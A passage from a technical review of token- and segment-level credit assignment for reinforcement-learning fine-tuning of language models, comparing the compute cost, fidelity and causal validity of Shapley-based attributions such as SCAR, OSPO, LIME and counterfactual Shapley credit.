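| Removing each token once | 54 |
| One order and its reverse | 106 |
| Owen values, balanced tree | about 2,800 |
| LIME with 5,000 copies | 5,000 |
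| Random orders, error below 0.05 for one token | about 156,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | about $9\times10^{15}$ |

### What training runs measured

Cao and colleagues timed SCAR on the summary task, using a 1-billion-parameter model and one A100 graphics processor (GPU). Training for 1,000 steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as players and 7 with phrases as players. If each step covers the stated batch of 64 summaries, that is 2.7 seconds per summary for tokens and 0.4 for phrases, including writing the summaries and updating the model.

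Assigning credit to tokens instead of phrases brought no clear benefit. In one run each, token-level and phrase-level SCAR reached similar rewards over the same number of steps. Cao and colleagues say token-level SCAR took too much compute to repeat, so their five-seed result on summaries presumably comes from the phrase-level version.

Cao and colleagues also plotted reward against GPU hours for this task, which is a more useful comparison than reward against training steps. Token-level SCAR fell behind attention-based credit, but phrase-level SCAR reached higher rewards than the baselines in the same GPU time. The plot shows only one run per method, and the paper has no similar plot for film reviews or dialogue.

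Koo and colleagues report that their attributions need up to $k^2$ passes through the reward model for a response of $k$ tokens, or 40,000 passes for 200 tokens. They don't give a total training time. Each pass also takes longer when the text is longer, so doubling the length raises the maximum computing time at least eightfold.

The 25 trials in the search over weights use 2,000 training responses in total, few compared with a full run on tens of thousands of prompts. But the sparse-reward baseline had no comparable search, and 25 trials of different learning rates or penalty strengths might have improved it too, without any attributions.

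OSPO needs far fewer scores. Nath and colleagues give a range of 13 to 40 coalitions for typical fashion queries of five to eight phrases, though their own formula gives 16 to 37. The measured average was about 39 because some queries have more phrases. They also simulated SCAR's nested groups on the same queries and counted 90 evaluations on average. They extrapolate that the gap would grow from 2.3-fold at eight phrases to eightfold at 50. Much of that saving comes from OSPO's limit of eight consecutive phrases per coalition. Without the limit, the number of coalitions would also grow quadratically.

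Limiting the total number of coalitions can reduce computation further, but the estimates then come from a random sample. Two of the settings Nath and colleagues tested had to sample for 39% and 61% of responses. They say the noisier estimates made these settings perform worse, but in their ESCI ablation both did better than some settings that scored every coalition.

### Does OSPO add 6% or 60%?

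Nath and colleagues report two very different figures for OSPO's overhead. Each retriever lookup takes about 4 milliseconds, and the attributions for one response take 160 milliseconds, which they report as a 5.8% overhead on the 2,749 milliseconds needed for generation. Elsewhere they say that OSPO took about 1.6 times as long as GRPO for the same number of steps. They call the figures consistent because the overhead accumulates, but adding 5.8% to every step would lengthen the whole run by only 5.8%.

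Part of the gap may arise because the 2,749 milliseconds of generation time covers all eight responses to a request. The table of timings lists it with a group size of eight. Attributions for eight responses would take 1,280 milliseconds, or 47% of that time, unless the lookups run in parallel. The rest of the gap is unexplained. The 1.6-fold figure is safer to use because it describes whole training runs.

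An OSPO run of 2,000 steps took about 24 hours on eight H200 processors. GRPO would have needed about 15 hours for the same number of steps. At these rates, OSPO reaches its target on the fashion data in about 4.8 hours (about 400 steps), while GRPO needs at least 6 hours (800 steps or more). Halving the steps therefore saved at least 20% of the time.

The result depends on a fast scorer. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that the added computing time is more noticeable with the reward model they use for customer summaries, and that a language-model judge would be slower still. If a judge took one second per call, scoring 39 coalitions one after another would add 39 seconds per response.

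### When each coalition is a new run

Scoring a finished text takes relatively little computing time because a reward model processes all its tokens at once, while a policy must generate them one after another. This advantage disappears if the policy has to regenerate the missing parts. In the three-segment maths example, four of the eight coalitions lack the answer line, so making 100 attempts for each would require up to 400 new solutions to credit a single original. With eight segments, 128 coalitions lack the answer line, and the total rises to 12,800. Crediting the segments only in the order written would require 800, because only eight beginnings of the solution need scores.

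For a team of agents, a coalition can require a complete new run. In his survey of multi-agent systems, Zhang estimates the cost of one run as

$$C \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(L_i\,c_{\text{tok}} + T_i\,c_{\text{tool}}\bigr) + C_{\text{orch}},$$

where agent $i$ processes $L_i$ tokens and makes $T_i$ tool calls, $c_{\text{tok}}$ and $c_{\text{tool}}$ are the costs of each, and $C_{\text{orch}}$ is the cost of coordinating the $K$ agents. GRPO with groups of eight already multiplies this by eight. Full Shapley values for three agents would multiply it by up to eight again, giving 64 runs per prompt, though runs with fewer agents usually cost less.

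With larger teams, even rough estimates require many runs. Zhang cites Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 system, which uses up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. At that size, sampling a single order of arrival or computing leave-one-out credit would each take about 100 team runs. Zhang describes ways to run parts of different rollouts at the same time, which shorten the wait but don't reduce the number of runs.

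A method can avoid most of this computation by rerunning less. SHARP masks a worker's report and reruns only the planner. SAVOIR needs up to 400 continuations per dialogue, but only when training its reward model, not the policy. The counterfactual method of Li, Lee and Bareinboim also has an estimator whose computation grows only linearly with the number of actions.

### When the overhead pays for itself

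If attributions make each training step use $c$ times as much compute and reduce the number of steps by a factor of $s$, they save compute overall when $s$ is greater than $c$. For OSPO on the fashion data, $c$ is about 1.6 and $s$ is at least 2. For token-level SCAR compared with phrase-level SCAR, $c$ is about 7 and $s$ is close to 1.

The cost of scoring relative to writing often decides the matter. In the earlier example of 100 independent tokens, measuring the effect of one choice took 1,600 responses under sparse reward but only two with exact token credits. Owen values for two responses would take about 20,000 scoring passes. If a pass costs 1% as much as writing a response, the total is equivalent to about 200 written responses, and the attributions save a lot. If it costs 10% as much, the total is about 2,000, and writing more responses is cheaper. (Since the tokens in this example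 have no joint effects, a single order of arrival would give the same credits in 100 passes per response.)

A fair test should therefore let the baseline use the same amount of compute in its own way. If GRPO's time grows in proportion to its group size, it could have sampled 12 or 13 responses per request instead of eight in the extra 60% of time that OSPO took. Nath and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of steps. More steps alone would probably not have helped GRPO, since its test performance had already collapsed, but a larger group might have.

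Few of the published comparisons hold total compute equal. Attention-based credit adds almost no compute to a step, and ShapE-GRPO uses the same candidate scores as its GRPO baseline, so comparing either method with its baseline at equal steps also keeps compute nearly equal. Among methods that score many partial texts, the main equal-compute comparison is SCAR's plot of reward against GPU hours. That plot omits RED, which needs only one scoring pass. Comparing SCAR with RED at equal GPU hours would show whether SCAR's thousands of extra passes are worth the compute.

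## Do the attributions describe the scoring function?

Thousands of extra scoring passes are worth running only if the resulting attributions describe the scoring function accurately. Fidelity is how well attributions predict its response to changes in its input. This is separate from efficiency, which fixes only the sum of the attributions.

Suppose a reward model scores a blank text 0, "not" −0.5, "good" 1 and "not good" −1. The Shapley value of "good" is ½(1 − 0) + ½(−1 + 0.5) = 0.25, and that of "not" is −1.25. The two sum to −1, as the efficiency axiom requires. The predicted score of a partial text is the sum of the attributions of the words that remain.

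| Text | Score | Predicted from Shapley values | Best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| not | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.875 |
| good | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| not good | −1 | −1 | −0.625 |

Both single-word predictions are off by 0.75. The predicted direction can also be wrong. Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the score from −1 to −0.5, but the positive attribution for "good" predicts a fall to −1.25. These errors occur because "not good" scores 1.5 below the sum of the two words' separate scores, and the Shapley value assigns half of this joint effect of −1.5 to each word. Even the best-fitting linear model is off by 0.375 on every text, so the error comes from using one number per word.

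The efficiency condition, restated in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), requires the attributions plus a constant to equal the full text's score. The constant is set to the blank text's score. With ten players, these two requirements leave 1,022 of the 1,024 coalitions unconstrained. Efficiency is also called "local accuracy", but it does not ensure a good fit for all texts close to the original.

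Fidelity can still be high. Koo and colleagues write that their attributions for "I like apples" approximate the score of each masked version, and this is true for their invented numbers. The largest error is 0.18, for "I apples", and the attributions account for 98% of the variation in the eight scores, compared with 49% in the "not good" example.

### Tests of fidelity

A deletion test removes tokens one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and plots the score. A smaller area under the curve counts as better. An insertion test adds tokens to a blank text in the same order, and a larger area counts as better.

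Both tests depend only on the ranking. The Shapley values rank "good" above "not", so the score goes −1, −0.5, 0 under deletion and 0, 1, −1 under insertion. The opposite ranking would give −1, 1, 0 and 0, −0.5, −1. The Shapley ranking therefore gets the best possible result on both tests, despite the large errors in the table.

Infidelity also takes the sizes into account. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which applies it to six models and seven prompts, describes it as how well attributions predict the actual change in a model's output under random perturbations. If a perturbation removes a random set $R$ of tokens, one can write it as

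$$\mathbb{E}_R\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in R}\phi_i-\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus R)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Infidelity depends on which sets of words the test removes, and each method does best on the kind of removal it was designed around. Leave-one-out credit gives "good" −0.5 and "not" −2. If the test removes one word at a time, infidelity is 0 for leave-one-out and 0.56 for the Shapley values. If it removes both words together a third of the time, infidelity is 0.75 for leave-one-out and 0.375 for the Shapley values.

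For LIME and KernelSHAP, a developer can also test the fitted linear model on perturbed copies left out of the fit. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, recommends knowing this surrogate fidelity, because an explanation of a poor surrogate may not describe the original model. However, the test can favour an uninformative explanation. In the ten-step proof, where every step is necessary, a surrogate that gives each step zero credit predicts the score exactly for 1,023 of the 1,024 copies. The Shapley values of 0.1 per step predict 0.5 for a half-finished proof, which scores 0.

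Another common check is to repeat the calculation with a new random seed. LIME draws different copies each time, so its coefficients vary. Suppose the scores of 5,000 copies scatter around the fitted line by about 1 point. Each coefficient then has a standard error of roughly 0.03, which is also the average credit per token in a 200-token response with a score of 6. Disagreement between seeds therefore reveals a real problem, but agreement doesn't show that the attributions are right. Dividing the reward evenly among the tokens gives the same result on every run, and exact Shapley values repeat the same errors each time.

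The deletion, insertion and infidelity tests all score texts with parts missing. An attribution method that blanks out words will tend to do well on these tests, whether or not the scores for such texts mean anything. The same survey warns that tests based on removing features, which researchers widely apply to both SHAP and LIME, have severe limitations as measures of faithfulness. A more relevant test for training would replace a phrase with something else the policy might have written.

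### What LIME's coefficients estimate

LIME was introduced without guarantees. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) later worked out what its coefficients converge to in the version for numerical data. This version sorts each feature's values into four bins, and the surrogate's inputs record only whether a perturbed copy's value falls into the same bin as the original's. If the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are on average proportional to the model's slopes, so LIME finds the features that matter.

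At some kernel widths, LIME gives an important feature a coefficient of zero. For example, a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 might have a value of 0.6 in this input, which puts it in the box from 0 to 0.67. Garreau and von Luxburg derive a formula for its coefficient, which is exactly zero at a kernel width of about 0.88, however steeply the model's output depends on the feature. They also show that the surrogate's local error generally stays above zero.

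Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, found that the text version of LIME, which doesn't divide the input space into boxes, gives sensible answers for simple models. For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately the model's weight for that word times the word's numerical value in the text. For small decision trees, the words that decide the outcome get large coefficients.

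The kernel width matters here too. In one example, the word "came" has a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default of 0.25 unsatisfactory in many respects. At that default, a copy missing half its words still has about half the weight of a nearly complete copy. LIME's "local" explanation of a long answer therefore depends heavily on texts missing a large share of their words.

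The guarantee that LIME's coefficients stabilise also requires very large samples. The number of copies needed for the guarantee grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling a response's vocabulary multiplies that number by at least 512. At the default kernel width, the bound also contains a factor of about $10^{69}$. This is a worst-case bound, and LIME may stabilise with far fewer copies in practice, but the guarantee does not cover 5,000 copies of a long response.

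By default, LIME's text version removes every occurrence of a word at once, so it can't assign different credit to a helpful "not" in one sentence and a harmful "not" in another. Koo and colleagues instead use a separate on/off variable for each token position, which avoids this problem but increases the number of coefficients to estimate.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) connects LIME to the attention-based credit of Chan and colleagues. It shows that, for a simple attention model, the leading term of a word's LIME coefficient is the word's attention weight times the last layer's response to the word's content. Plain attention omits this response, which can be negative, so LIME can give a negative coefficient to a word with a large attention weight.

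### When attributions predict no better than guessing

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known negative result, which covers any method that is complete and linear. Completeness is efficiency measured from the model's average output over some baseline distribution, and linearity includes the additivity axiom. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input.

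Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for moderately rich classes of models, using such attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the input can be no better than random guessing. An example is whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output. Neural networks are easily rich enough for this result to apply. The methods also came close to random guessing in the paper's experiments.

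Suppose two reward models score answers only by length. Both give 5 to a 200-token answer and average 3 over the baseline distribution, so completeness requires an attribution of +2 for length in both. The first model's score keeps rising beyond 200 tokens, while the second's peaks at 150 and is already falling at 200. The attributions are identical, but a policy would raise its score by writing more under the first model and less under the second.

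The theorem does not apply directly to tokens that are either present or absent. Its proof needs continuous features, or discrete ones with more than a few possible values. For a single token with only two states, the attribution is exactly the change in score from adding it. (With two or more tokens, joint effects can still spoil the prediction, as "not good" shows.)

The attribution of "good" compares it with a blank, so it doesn't show whether "great" would have scored higher. A policy has to choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens. The reasoning behind the theorem seems relevant to that choice, even though the formal result may not cover it.

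Bilodeau and colleagues also identify questions that can be answered reliably. Attributions work for linear models, and a gradient correctly predicts the effect of a tiny change. For larger changes, one can query the model repeatedly near the input. This is often easy with a reward model, since one can compare "great" with "good" by scoring the sentence with each word. GRPO similarly compares the scores of whole responses, though these differ in many words at once.

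*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) objects even to exact Shapley values. It compares them with a logical method that selects the features needed to guarantee a prediction, and reports cases in which an irrelevant feature gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The objection is strongest against using Shapley values to decide whether a feature matters at all. A developer dividing a reward may reasonably care about the average effect instead.

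Correlated features cause a related problem. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose longer answers in a preference dataset also tend to have more bullet points. One reward model might learn to reward length and another bullet points, and both could fit the data equally well. Faithful attributions for the two models would then disagree. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. This makes the ranking more stable, but if the policy trains on only one reward model, the average describes the ensemble rather than the model that scores the policy's answers.

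### Scorers that treat perturbed text differently

In 2020, Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers designed to mislead LIME and SHAP. Each classifier used a detector to separate realistic inputs from unrealistic ones, then applied a discriminatory rule to the realistic inputs and a harmless rule to the rest. LIME and SHAP mostly query perturbed inputs, which the detector classified as unrealistic. Their explanations therefore tended to describe the harmless rule, although the classifier applied the discriminatory one to real people.

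Something similar can happen in a reward model without an attacker, because training doesn't determine how the model scores texts with gaps. Suppose it scores any text with a gap by the number of words left. The attributions would then reflect only that word count, even if the model scores complete answers sensibly.

A fidelity test that uses the same gaps would still show high fidelity, because the attributions would predict the scores of other damaged texts very well. Only edits that leave the text fluent, such as swapping one sentence for another plausible one, would reveal the mismatch.

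### Adding interactions

The most direct reply to the "not good" problem is to report joint effects separately. In 1999, Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended the Shapley value to groups of players. For a pair, their interaction index is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the amount that two players jointly add beyond the sum of what each adds alone, and the outer sum averages this amount over the possible sets of other players. "Not good" has no other players, so the index is just the bracket, −1.5. An explanation that assigns −0.5 to "not", 1 to "good" and −1.5 to the pair reproduces all four scores exactly.

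Longer texts can have joint effects among three or more words, which pairwise interactions don't capture. In the ten-step proof, only a term for all ten steps together gives the right scores. Someone studying a reward model could still learn a lot from a short list of large interactions, for example that the model rewards an apology only when a refusal follows.

PPO takes one reward per token, so training has to assign the pair's −1.5 to one word or split it between them. Splitting it evenly gives back the Shapley values. Assigning it all to the later word gives "not" and "good" −0.5 each, which is the change in score as the policy writes each word and therefore the reward RED uses. These rewards would also fail a fidelity test, since they predict −0.5 for "good" alone when its score is 1. Yet RED's rewards leave the best policy unchanged. A token reward can thus be useful for training without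 describing the scorer faithfully, if it has some other justification. SCAR's justification depends more on the attributions themselves.

### Evidence from language models

Recent tests on language models moderately support LIME and SHAP as descriptions of a model's decisions. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares LIME, KernelSHAP and S1-SHAP (a variant that uses log-odds instead of probabilities) on small language models that make decisions such as whether a patient's case is an emergency.

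The study measures comprehensiveness (the drop in the model's output after removing the top-ranked words) and sufficiency (the drop after keeping only those words), and it also uses the deletion test. All three methods consistently did better than leave-one-out credit and a random ranking. Some of the advantage over leave-one-out may exist because the tests remove several words together.

The table below shows the results for the emergency decisions. Lower is better in both columns, and a negative sufficiency means that the top-ranked words alone produced a higher output than the full text.

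| Method | Sufficiency | Area under deletion curve |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.096 | 0.194 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.108 | 0.211 |
| S1-SHAP | −0.124 | 0.180 |

KernelSHAP beats LIME on sufficiency but loses to it on deletion, so neither describes these models better overall. The output scale also affected the comparison between methods. S1-SHAP did significantly better than KernelSHAP across four models when the study measured changes in log-odds, but the two were indistinguishable when it measured changes in probability on natural inputs.

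Near 0 and 1, large changes in log-odds look small when expressed as probabilities. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-odds. Reward models largely avoid this problem because the gap between two raw reward scores is the log-odds that a judge prefers one response to the other. The problem returns if developers use a curved function to squash the scores into a fixed range before computing attributions.

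A test on a model's internal features was less encouraging. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's attributions for 116 features with the effects of changing each feature's strength inside the model (steering). The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into separate components.

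The sizes of the attributions correlated moderately with the sizes of the steering effects, at 0.256 for a linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network. The correlations for direction were −0.054 and −0.157, neither statistically significant. The linear classifier's plain weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.410. These features are not tokens, so the numbers don't transfer directly to reward attribution. Still, SHAP failed to predict the sign here, and SCAR's main advantage over attention is that it can give negative credit.

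No published study seems to have measured the fidelity of SHAP or LIME on a reward model, although SCAR and the work of Koo and colleagues both use reward models as scorers. Koo and colleagues describe the methods as sensitive to noise and treat the attributions as uncertain estimates, which is why they search for the weight to give each method. Because each method's weight is the same for all responses, the search can reduce the influence of a method that is often wrong, but it can't correct a wrong attribution for a particular token.

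### OSPO's correlation test

Nath and colleagues report the closest thing to a fidelity test in this line of work in their appendix, using a retriever as the scorer. They took 200 requests from the H&M evaluation set and had the trained 7-billion-parameter policy write eight queries for each. They split the queries into phrases, submitted each phrase by itself to the retriever, and used the resulting ranking score as the phrase's "ground truth". Over 1,312 phrases, they calculated the rank correlation between this score and the credit each method assigned.

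| Source of credit | Correlation with the phrase's score alone |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.001 |
| Retriever's attention weights | 0.078 |
| TF-IDF (rarity of the words) | 0.079 |
| OSPO | 0.289 |

Nath and colleagues conclude that OSPO's credit reflects "genuine retrieval causality" and that its correlation is 3.3 times as strong as attention's, though their own figures give a ratio of 3.7. No correlation can be calculated for GRPO because it gives every phrase the same credit.

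The test is partly circular because its ground truth, a phrase's score alone, is also one of the terms that OSPO averages to get the attribution. That term is what the phrase adds to the empty query, which scores 0. In the earlier example, the 0.54 for "blue midi dress" is an average that includes 0.60, the score that this test would use as ground truth.

In a query of $N$ phrases, where $N$ is at most eight, each attribution is an average of $N$ terms. If the terms were unrelated and equally variable, the average would have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with any one of them. That is 0.41 for six phrases and 0.35 for eight, both higher than the 0.289 that Nath and colleagues observed. The comparison is rough, because real terms differ in how much they vary and the formula is for Pearson rather than rank correlation. But a correlation of 0.289 could arise even if the other terms were noise.

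The count of 1,312 phrases is also hard to explain, because 1,600 queries averaging eight phrases each should contain roughly 13,000. A count of 1,312 would fit about one query per request. The reported significance levels may also be too optimistic if the tests assume that phrases from the same query are independent.

The low figure for attention is more informative, because attention weights don't contain the phrase's score. They are evidently a poor measure of what a phrase retrieves by itself, which is a reasonable argument against using them as credit for search. But a phrase can be useful in a query without retrieving much alone. For example, "summer wedding" may find few of the right products unless "blue midi dress" comes before it.

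Removing a phrase from the middle of a query and measuring the drop in the ranking score would avoid the circularity, because OSPO never scores queries with gaps and so doesn't use that drop in its attributions. At about 4 milliseconds per lookup, measuring it for all 1,312 phrases would take around five seconds. Some of the shortened queries would read oddly, but the retriever could also score versions in which the policy had written a different phrase in the same place.

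## Do the attributions track causal influence?

The causal influence of a choice is how much the expected outcome would have changed if the policy had chosen differently and continued from there. Most of the attribution methods in the earlier sections instead edit one part of a finished response, leave the later parts unchanged and score the result.

Suppose a response opens with "I can't help with that", spends three more sentences refusing and scores 1. Replacing only the opening with "Sure" leaves a refusal with an odd first word, which might score 0.8. But if the policy had opened with "Sure", it would probably have gone on to help, and the response might have scored 5. The small change in score after the edit makes the opening look unimportant, even though it led to the refusal and the low score.

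An edit can also exaggerate a word's influence on the score. Suppose a travel guide gives every distance in kilometres and scores 5. Changing only the first distance to miles makes the guide inconsistent and might lower its score to 3. If the policy had written the first distance in miles, it would have used miles throughout and probably still have scored 5.

An attribution based on these edits could pass a fidelity test, because the reward model does give the edited texts those scores. But training needs each token's correct credit, which depends on what the policy goes on to write, according to the theorem of He and colleagues.

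The difference disappears for the last segment of a response, provided the removal rule replaces that segment with something the policy might have written there. The difference is usually largest for early choices, such as the method of a proof or the plan for an agent's run.

### Success rates along the way

In the three-segment maths answer, the policy's success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6 after the key idea, to 0.9 after the algebra and to 1 after the answer line. Each rise is the influence of the segment just added, here called its step advantage.

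| Credit | Idea *a* | Algebra *b* | Answer *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, deletion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, regeneration | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Step advantage | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Deletion gives all the credit to the segment with the least influence. Regeneration uses the same policy as the step advantages, but it also scores coalitions that keep the original answer line while the policy rewrites the idea before it. A left-to-right run would produce such a text only by coincidence.

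PPO's value network is supposed to predict these success rates. *VinePPO* (ICML 2025) reports that value networks do this poorly. It replaces them with rollouts, in which the policy completes an unfinished solution several times and the average reward serves as the estimate. These estimates are unbiased, so they avoid the consistent errors a value network can make on certain kinds of steps.

On several mathematical reasoning tasks, *VinePPO* consistently outperformed PPO and methods without credit assignment. It also reached higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy, which suggests that its policy generalized better to new problems.

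Unbiased estimates can still be noisy. With ten completions per prefix, the estimated advantage of the algebra has a standard error of about 0.18, while the true advantage is 0.3. A hundred completions per prefix reduce the standard error to about 0.06.

Researchers also use rollouts to study reasoning without training on the results. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan and colleagues had a model rewrite individual sentences of its reasoning many times and continue from each version to a final answer. They compared continuations from the original sentence with continuations from a sentence of different meaning. The most influential sentences tended to make a plan or go back over earlier work.

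Comparing a segment with its alternatives gives larger numbers than the step advantage, which compares it with the policy's average, including attempts where the policy writes the same thing again. Suppose the policy finds the key idea in a quarter of its attempts, and its success rate is 0.6 with the idea and about 0.07 without it. Its overall success rate is then 0.2, so the idea raises success by 0.53 compared with the alternatives but by only 0.4 compared with the average.

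If the policy takes a step with probability $p$, the step's advantage is $1-p$ times its effect relative to the alternatives. A step that raises the probability of success by 0.5 but that the policy takes 99% of the time has an advantage of only 0.005. This is appropriate for training, since the policy has almost nothing left to learn there. The 0.5 is more useful to someone who wants to know which steps a solution depends on.

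### Returning to the same state

Rollouts from the middle of a response have to start from the internal state the model had reached at that point in the original run. Most methods recreate this state by feeding the text so far back to the model as a new prompt, but the result can differ slightly from the original.

In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the effect of feeding text back into a model instead of resuming from its saved internal state. The study compared three sets of continuations. The first resumed from the saved state, the second repeated the first exactly to show how much results vary anyway, and the third fed the text back in. The differences from feeding text back seemed to average out to zero, so averages over many tokens are largely unaffected.

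Lists of the most influential tokens are less reliable. Matteson measured the overlap between two lists as the number of tokens on both divided by the number on either. The overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 between fed-back and resumed runs, and from 0.63 to 0.96 between identical runs. At an overlap of 0.34, two lists of 100 tokens share about 51.

For agents, the state includes the outside world. Zhang proves that comparing two actions gives an unbiased estimate of their difference if both branches start from the same full state and share the same continuation policy, scorer and treatment of randomness. Without these matched conditions, records of past runs may not even show whether an action helped or hurt.

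Suppose an agent uses tool A whenever a hidden setting is on and tool B whenever it is off, and every run succeeds. The records would be the same whether A always works and B fails when the setting is on, or B always works and A fails when the setting is off. If the setting is on half the time, always using A instead of B would raise the success rate by 0.5 in the first case and lower it by 0.5 in the second.

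Zhang also suggests that SCAR's Shapley values could serve as a gold standard for judging cheaper methods. That could work for methods that divide up the same reward-model scores, but the values are a poor standard for causal influence because SCAR never has the policy generate a new continuation after a segment is removed. Zhang says to treat credit from judges and value networks as a proxy until someone checks it against real continuations, and the same should apply to credit from SCAR.

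### Counterfactual Shapley values

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but let the rest of the run respond to each change. They start from a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes and a random disturbance. Changing one variable while keeping the disturbances fixed gives a counterfactual, such as how a backgammon game would have gone with a different move but the same dice rolls.

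The players are the actions in a finished run. A coalition here contains the actions to replace, and its value is the original outcome minus the outcome of a rerun:

$$f(\mathbf z)=Y-Y^{\mathbf z}.$$

The rerun follows these rules:

- At a step in the coalition, a baseline policy chooses a new action.
- At any other step, the rerun repeats the original action if it is in the same state as the original run. Otherwise the current policy chooses.
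- The environment repeats its original response if the state and action both match. Otherwise it responds afresh.

A rerun can therefore leave the original path and later return to it. During training, the baseline is the current policy, so the credit reflects how the action compared with what the policy usually does.

Li and colleagues ask a credit assignment method to meet four criteria:

- Causal admissibility: an action that doesn't affect the outcome gets zero credit.
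- Causal power: an action that does affect the outcome gets nonzero credit.
- Causal normality: of two actions with equal effects, the one whose alternatives are more probable under the baseline gets more credit.
- Causal effect scaling: with the same baseline, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

They claim to prove that their credits meet all four. Causal admissibility follows from the null player axiom. The proof of causal power overlooks that positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a policy always uses British spelling, the baseline always uses American spelling, and a text with two such words scores 1 if their spellings match. Replacing one word loses the reward, but replacing both keeps it. Each word contributes +1 when it is replaced first and −1 when it is replaced second, so both get zero credit even though replacing either one alone changes the reward.

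The credits from a single run also still include some luck. Suppose a coin flip gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, whatever the agent does, and the policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. Under the rules, the coin is flipped again whenever the action changes, so the action gets a credit of 0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss. These credits average to zero over many runs, as they should.

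### What the definition gives for text

Li and colleagues do not apply their method to text. What follows is a derivation from their definition, not a result of theirs.

A language model's state contains everything written so far, so if a redrawn segment never repeats the original, the rerun can't return to the original path, and the policy redraws every later segment too. A coalition's expected value then depends only on the earliest segment it replaces. In the maths answer, replacing the idea lowers the expected value by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, whatever else the coalition replaces. The drop is 0.4 if the earliest replaced segment is the algebra, and 0.1 if it is the answer line.

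Write $A_k$ for the step advantage of segment $k$. The rerun loses $A_k$ if the coalition replaces any of the first $k$ segments. All $k$ are equally able to cause this loss, so the Shapley value divides $A_k$ equally among them, and the credit of segment $t$ is

$$\phi_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\frac{A_k}{k}.$$

This gives the idea 0.4 + 0.3/2 + 0.1/3 = 0.583, the algebra 0.183, and the answer line 0.033. The credits sum to 0.8, but early segments receive a share of every later gain.

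This can reward empty text. Suppose the solution starts with "Let's work through this carefully", which leaves the success rate at 0.2. The step advantages are now 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the credits are 0.325, 0.325, 0.125 and 0.025. The opening gets the same credit as the key idea, because replacing it makes the policy start over and usually miss the idea.

Over many runs, the opening's share of later step advantages averages to zero, because after the same opening the policy sometimes finds the idea and sometimes doesn't. The average credit of segment $t$, over all runs with the same text up to and including that segment, is therefore $A_t/t$.

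| Segment | Step advantage | Credit in this run | Average credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea *a* | 0.4 | 0.583 | 0.4 |
| Algebra *b* | 0.3 | 0.183 | 0.15 |
| Answer *c* | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

For text, then, this method on average gives each segment the same step advantage that rollouts from each prefix estimate, but divided by the segment's position. Causal influence gives no reason to divide by position, since the hundredth sentence of a proof can matter as much as the first.

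The formula fits sentences better than tokens. A redrawn token often repeats the original, which keeps the rerun on the original path. If the policy was certain to write a token, redrawing it changes nothing and the token gets zero credit.

### The gradient lemma

Li and colleagues claim that training on their credits gives the same average update as training on the original outcome. Their lemma, which has the same form in Li and colleagues' technical report of May 2026, is

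$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t \phi_t\,\nabla\log\pi_t\Bigr]=\mathbb E\Bigl[Y\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_t\Bigr],$$

where $\nabla\log\pi_t$ is the direction that makes the action at step $t$ more likely. The left side multiplies each direction by that step's own credit.

The proof in the appendix uses the total credit instead. By efficiency, this total is $Y$ minus the outcome of a rerun that replaces every action. The rerun's outcome doesn't depend on the original actions, so it drops out of the average. This establishes

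$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_s \phi_s\Bigr)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_t\Bigr]=\mathbb E\Bigl[Y\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_t\Bigr],$$

which multiplies each direction by the credits of all steps. To get from here to the lemma, the products of one step's credit with another step's direction would have to average out to zero in total. The proof doesn't address them.

In the text case they don't average out. The gain from segment $t$ is spread equally over the first $t$ segments, so segment $t$ itself receives only $1/t$ of it. The other shares go to earlier segments, and the lemma's left side doesn't count them towards the choice of segment $t$. PPO's reward-to-go also leaves them out, because it starts at segment $t$.

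The answer line therefore gets a third of the correct update, and the last of 100 sentences gets 1%. This is milder than the problem with SCAR, whose credits can push a token in the wrong direction. Each segment's average update still points the right way, but because all segments share the model's parameters, the combined update favors improving openings over endings.

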